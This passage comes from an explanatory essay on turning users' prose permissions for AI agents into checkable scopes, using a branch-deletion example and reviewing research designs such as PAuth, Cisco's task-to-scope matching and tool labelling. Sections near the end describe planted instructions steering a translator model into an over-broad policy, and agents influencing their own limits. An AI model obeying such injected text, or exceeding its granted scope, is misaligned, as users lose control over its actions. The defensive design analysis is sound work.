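Even so, a machine can't necessarily check every sentence it can read. The agency's sentence covered one decision, whether a program could copy the picture. A permission for an agent has to cover many different actions, and several companies' systems may have to interpret it the same way. South and colleagues point out that "sensitive data" or "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts, and conclude that prose isn't reliable enough to be the only limit on an agent. Translating the prose fixes one interpretation before the work begins, and a person can inspect it.

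### Translating the branch request

For the request "clean up my old branches", a translation could work as follows:

1. **The sentence.** The user types the request.
2. **A proposed scope.** A model suggests one reading in a fixed format: the action is deleting a branch, the object is any branch on this computer whose changes are already in the main version, and the permission ends with the session.
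3. **A human check.** The program applies this scope to the repository and shows the user the six branches it covers. It also lists the seven other old branches that it leaves out. The user can approve the scope or correct it, for instance by adding their own four branches on the server.
4. **Enforcement.** Before each deletion, the program looks up where the branch is and whether the main version contains its changes. No model takes part.
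5. **A question.** If the agent proposes deleting `search-fix` from the server, the program tells the user that this is outside the approved scope and asks whether to allow it.

In the third step, the program could save either the six branch names or the condition that picked them out. If the user merged a seventh branch that afternoon, the condition would cover it but the list wouldn't. A list is safer for a single clean-up because the user has seen everything on it, but it would be useless for a clean-up every Friday because next month's branches don't exist yet. South and colleagues warn that instructions can become outdated as new resources appear, and a condition is more exposed to this risk.

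The answer in the fifth step needs a scope too. A "yes" to deleting `search-fix` could cover that branch alone or every stale branch on the server, and the program shouldn't assume either.

### A signed delegation with a reviewed policy

South and colleagues combine this kind of translation with a way to prove whom an agent is acting for. Their design extends OpenID Connect, a system built on OAuth that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. Their extension uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and gives details such as its known limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two, includes an expiry time for the authority, and can carry a summary of the agent's goal and its limits. A website can then check that a particular person gave this agent this authority.

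In the paper's example, a user writes in prose that an agent may read and write in the directories about "projectAlpha" but must stay out of financial folders. A model turns this into a policy that lists the projectAlpha directories and denies access to one named "financials2023". The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

Such a translation might fail if the model works from names alone. The folder in the example is easy to recognise because it is called "financials2023", but the model could miss salary data in a folder called "misc". A reviewer who saw only the resulting rules would probably miss the data too.

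South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from limits on resources, such as files and databases. They recommend enforcing resource limits, because resources are easier to list and a conventional program can reliably block access to them. However, a resource limit does little to control what the agent does with a file it may edit. They didn't test how accurately models translate requests, and they leave that to future work.

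### PAuth derives the expected calls from the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that puts limits on tasks. PAuth has each service work out exactly which calls the user's task requires, instead of relying on a broad OAuth scope. In the main example, a user asks the agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, pay off a quarter of it from a Chase account.

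The user signs the text, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program, written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Conventional software then extracts the part that matters to that bank. For Chase, the result is roughly:

transfer(from: user's Chase account, to: user's Citi card, amount: Citi balance ÷ 4), only if Citi balance > 1000

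The paper calls this a slice. Chase still needs the Citi balance, but the agent might report a false one, so Citi signs its answer together with a record of how it produced the figure. If Citi reports $1,200, Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000 and calculates a payment of $300. A request to pay $301, or to pay $300 to somebody else, doesn't match, so Chase asks the user. A scope with a fixed amount wouldn't work here, because nobody knows the amount until Citi replies.

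The evaluation of PAuth covered 100 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. It also included 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition.

| Version of the 100 tasks | Tasks completed without a question to the user | Departures stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 | 634 of 634 |
| Wording with missing details added | 100 | 634 of 634 |

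When PAuth stops a call, it asks the user whether to allow it and never refuses outright. Its protection therefore depends on how people answer, and users of coding agents approve nearly everything. Questions about departures from a signed task would at least be rarer and more specific than ordinary approval prompts.

The perfect scores apply to clear requests, since Sharma and colleagues assume that the task has only one meaning and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Even for these, 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The first row is closer to what users would experience, since 29 of the original tasks left out a detail or referred to information stored elsewhere. One asked the agent to "check and update my rent payment for the next month" without giving the new rent. PAuth marks such a value as unknown, and no call can match it, so the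 user has to decide.

PAuth also reduces privacy because each service must see the text of the whole task. A bank, for example, would learn about the shopping that a payment was for.

### Matching tasks to OAuth scopes

A service that already uses OAuth could keep its scopes and check whether each one suits the task. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) proposes this approach. A trusted intermediary records the user's request before the agent receives it and passes a copy to the authorization server. When the agent asks for access to a tool, the server compares that tool with the original request and issues a token only for the scopes that match.

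The researchers tried two ways of making the comparison. In the first, a model describes an ideal tool for the task, and software measures how closely the descriptions of the available tools match that description. In the second, a model reads the task and the requested tool's description and judges whether the tool suits the task. The researchers created tasks that needed one, two or three tools from 12 real tool collections, and mixed suitable requests with unsuitable ones.

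| Method and tasks | Accuracy | Suitable requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, one tool | 77% | 55% |
| Model's judgement, one tool | 96% | 99% |
| Model's judgement, two tools | 86% | 82% |
| Model's judgement, three tools | 72% | 57% |

Errors accumulate when a task needs several tools. If the server approves each suitable tool 57% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it approves all the tools for a three-tool task only about 19% of the time (0.57³). El Helou and colleagues report a combined wrongful-refusal rate of 78% for three-tool tasks, close to the 81% this estimate implies. About a fifth of the tools the server approved for these tasks were unsuitable.

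Part of the difficulty came from the wording of the tasks, because the researchers had asked a model to write realistic ones that didn't name the tools they required. On a public collection whose tasks often listed the actions one by one, the server approved 86% of suitable requests even when a task needed three tools. The tests used GPT-4o, so a current model would probably do better.

A more accurate model wouldn't make the scopes narrower. If the branch request matched a tool called "delete branch", the token would cover all 20 branches. PAuth can distinguish between branches, but every service has to run its own translation.

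### Sorting tools by their consequences

In the designs so far, a model works from the user's request. Yan leaves the user's rules as they are and has a model label every tool by what it can do, the sensitivity of the data it handles and whether it affects anyone else. The user sets a rule such as "never delete anything", and a program applies it to all tools with the matching label.

Three people labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. Its action labels matched the human labels exactly for 69% of those, and it got the main action right for 90%. The model did much better than simpler methods. On all 120 tools, it matched exactly 72.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a search for keywords such as "delete".

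To see what the errors would do in practice, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent uncertain cases to the user, the first figure fell to 11% and the second rose to 7%. Most mistakes never reached the user because the model was confident about them. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

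Labels could also change from one run to the next. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and the action label varied for five of them. Each of ten clear tools always received the same action label. The program saves each label after the first run, so users would see consistent behaviour, but a wrong label would stay wrong until somebody noticed it.

### What 21 proposals have in common

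These designs belong to a larger field. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, published between 2024 and early summer 2026. They looked for three features in particular:

- **Low effort for the user.** Twelve proposals have it. In six of these, users write their permissions in prose. Another five predict the permissions from the task, and one predicts them from the user's past decisions.
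- **Formal rules.** Eleven proposals define permissions in a precise system, such as labels that control where private data can go.
- **Deterministic enforcement.** In twelve, a conventional program or the user decides whether an action breaks the rules, and no model does.

None of the 21 has all three features. Of the twelve that save effort, five also have deterministic enforcement and two others have formal rules. Michael and Roesner think all three can be combined, since each pair of features already exists somewhere.

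Whether PAuth would fill the gap depends on whether its enforcement counts as deterministic. The user writes a sentence, the slice is precise, and no model takes part in the final check. But a model writes the code behind the slice for each task, and by the survey's definition, enforcement isn't deterministic if a model generates its code. PAuth also saves effort only if the user's sentence is already complete.

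The survey also found that only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. This is a serious omission for any system that translates prose, because people may not notice a translation error until the agent has started work.

### When a model writes its own limits

If the agent translates the request into a scope, it sets its own limits. An honest agent that misreads "my old branches" would write the same mistake into its scope. A manipulated agent poses a greater risk. South and colleagues warn that planted instructions could lead a model to write or accept a policy that goes beyond what the user intended.

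Designers usually have something other than the agent do the translating, before the agent reads any outside material. In Cisco's design, the intermediary captures the request first. In PAuth, the services do the translating, using models that can't access the web or the agent's conversation. Sharma and colleagues say this makes it impossible to plant instructions for the translator, but that seems too strong, because each translator also reads tool descriptions from all the connected services, and a malicious service could hide instructions there. Yan acknowledges this risk for tool labels but didn't test it.

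PAuth's agent can also regain some influence over its own limits. Suppose the user asks it to email "the third address in my contacts file". The services can't predict that address, so the agent may look it up and put it into the task before the user signs. The system highlights the change, but if someone has tampered with the file, the only safeguard is the user noticing that the address is wrong.

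A separate translator protects users less well from honest misreadings than from a hijacked agent. Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation will nearly always lead to an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match a wrong call by accident. This is convincing when an attacker chooses the call, but less so when the agent and the translator are similar models reading the same vague sentence. Both might take "my old branches" to mean all 13, and then the wrong rule would match the wrong call because both came from the same misreading.

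### Translating a vague request

Even a perfect translator can't supply a decision the user never made. If the user doesn't specify whether the agent may delete branches from the server, a faithful translation has to leave that open, but the program has to either allow or block the deletion. A translator that picks one makes the scope more precise than the request. This can be worse than leaving the request in prose, because a person reading the scope can't tell from it that the user left the question open.

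Templates are one remedy. A template for deleting branches could have fields for their location, their owner and whether the main version contains their changes. The translator would fill in only what the request settles, and the program would ask about the rest. For "clean up my old branches", the location would stay blank, and the program would ask the user one question about the server. PAuth handles missing details in much the same way, using unknown values.

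Somebody has to design the templates, though, and they reveal only the omissions that the designer anticipated. A template without a field for ownership would not prompt a question about colleagues' branches. Adding fields catches more omissions, but answering the extra questions eventually takes longer than deleting the branches by hand. Templates therefore make most sense for common actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

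Some vague terms don't fit into a field. "Old" could become "untouched for 90 days", which a program can check, but the user may never have had a number in mind. The program could propose 90 days and show which branches it would include, so the user only has to recognise a bad result.

### Whether users can check the translation

Every design that relies on review assumes that people can spot mistakes. South and colleagues admit that reviewers may miss subtle errors, and that checking becomes harder as a policy grows. Even simple tasks can require many rules. PAuth generated between 3 and 12 rules for each task in four of its five groups, and between 13 and 24 for each shopping task, though few shoppers would read 24 rules before a purchase.

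PAuth avoids this by having the user review only the sentence. This is much easier, but the user never sees the translation and so can't correct it. Sharma and colleagues' stated assumptions include a correct translation and a user who carefully reviews every task. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them faithful, but ordinary users wouldn't have anyone to do this for them.

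Showing users what a scope would do seems more promising than showing them the scope itself. The user with 20 branches doesn't need to understand a rule about merged changes to notice a colleague's branch in a list of 13. The branches left out matter too, because a scope that is too narrow looks sensible until the user sees what is missing. A preview works less well for permissions that cover future events. A program can't list next month's emails, but it could show which of last month's emails the rule would have covered.

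None of these studies measured whether users catch translation errors. South and colleagues ran no experiment, the PAuth and Cisco tests involved no users, and Yan's user study relied on labels that a researcher had already checked. Researchers could give people a request and a translated scope with one deliberate mistake, and count how many find it. Some people would see the scope as rules and others as a list of affected items.

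### When the sentence and the scope disagree

Translation leaves two versions of the permission, the original sentence and the scope, and they may conflict. Suppose the user types "clean up my old branches, but leave search-fix", and the translation drops the exception. The scope then permits deleting `search-fix`, which the sentence forbids. If the agent deletes the branch, somebody has to decide whether it had permission.

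Creative Commons publishes each of its standard copyright licences in three versions: a full legal text, a short summary for ordinary readers and a version that software can read. The summary states that it isn't the licence, so the legal text governs. This works because lawyers wrote the legal text carefully and the other versions are derived from it. An agent's permission usually has no such authoritative text, because the original sentence may be vague and the scope translated from it, though exact, may be wrong.

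The designs for agents differ in how much authority they give the prose. South and colleagues treat prose as guidance and use the structured policy to determine what the agent can do. In PAuth, all authority comes from the signed sentence, but each service enforces its own translation of it, so two services could in principle enforce different versions of the same task.

Other designs have the user sign both the prose and the structured limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, includes a signed record for purchases an agent makes while the user is away. In its original form, the record combined a description in ordinary language with structured limits, such as permitted merchants and an expiry time. The agent wrote the description and the user confirmed it, so the signed words weren't necessarily the user's own. A draft on agent operation authorization, submitted to the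 Internet Engineering Task Force, also ties the user's words to structured limits. A signature can prove what the user approved and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't prove that the prose and the limits mean the same thing.

What the software should allow is a separate question from who is responsible afterwards. The safest rule for the software is to require both the scope and the original sentence to permit an action, and to ask the user when they differ. A program would check the scope, and a model would check for conflicts with the original sentence. The model would sometimes miss a conflict, as permission checkers do, but it couldn't widen the scope, and its false alarms would only cause unnecessary questions. In the example, a model that still had the original sentence could detect the words "leave search-fix" and stop the deletion.

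Responsibility depends more on what the user saw. If the user approved a list that included `search-fix` by name, that approval is later and more specific than the original sentence, and an agent could reasonably rely on it. If the user saw only a line of code, or nothing at all, the original sentence is much better evidence of what they wanted. A system should therefore keep the sentence, the scope and a record of what it showed the user.

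Under Section 44b of German copyright law, a reservation like the one in the LAION case has no effect unless it is machine-readable, however clear it is to a person. The missing translation worked against the photographer, because copying was allowed unless somebody had validly objected. The same approach would be risky for an agent's limits, since a limit that wasn't translated would have no effect. It is much safer for grants, because if the program can't translate part of what the user allowed, the agent has less permission than the user intended and can ask for the rest.
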